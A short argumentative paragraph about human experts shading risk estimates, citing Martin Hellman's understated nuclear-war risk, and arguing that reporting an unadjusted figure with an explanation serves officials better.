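Experts sometimes shade the estimates they report with good intentions, as Martin Hellman did when he understated the risk of nuclear war. But once officials know that experts do this, they have to guess how far to correct each number, and in which direction. An expert who fears that 10% will sound absurd can report 10% unchanged and explain why it isn't absurd.
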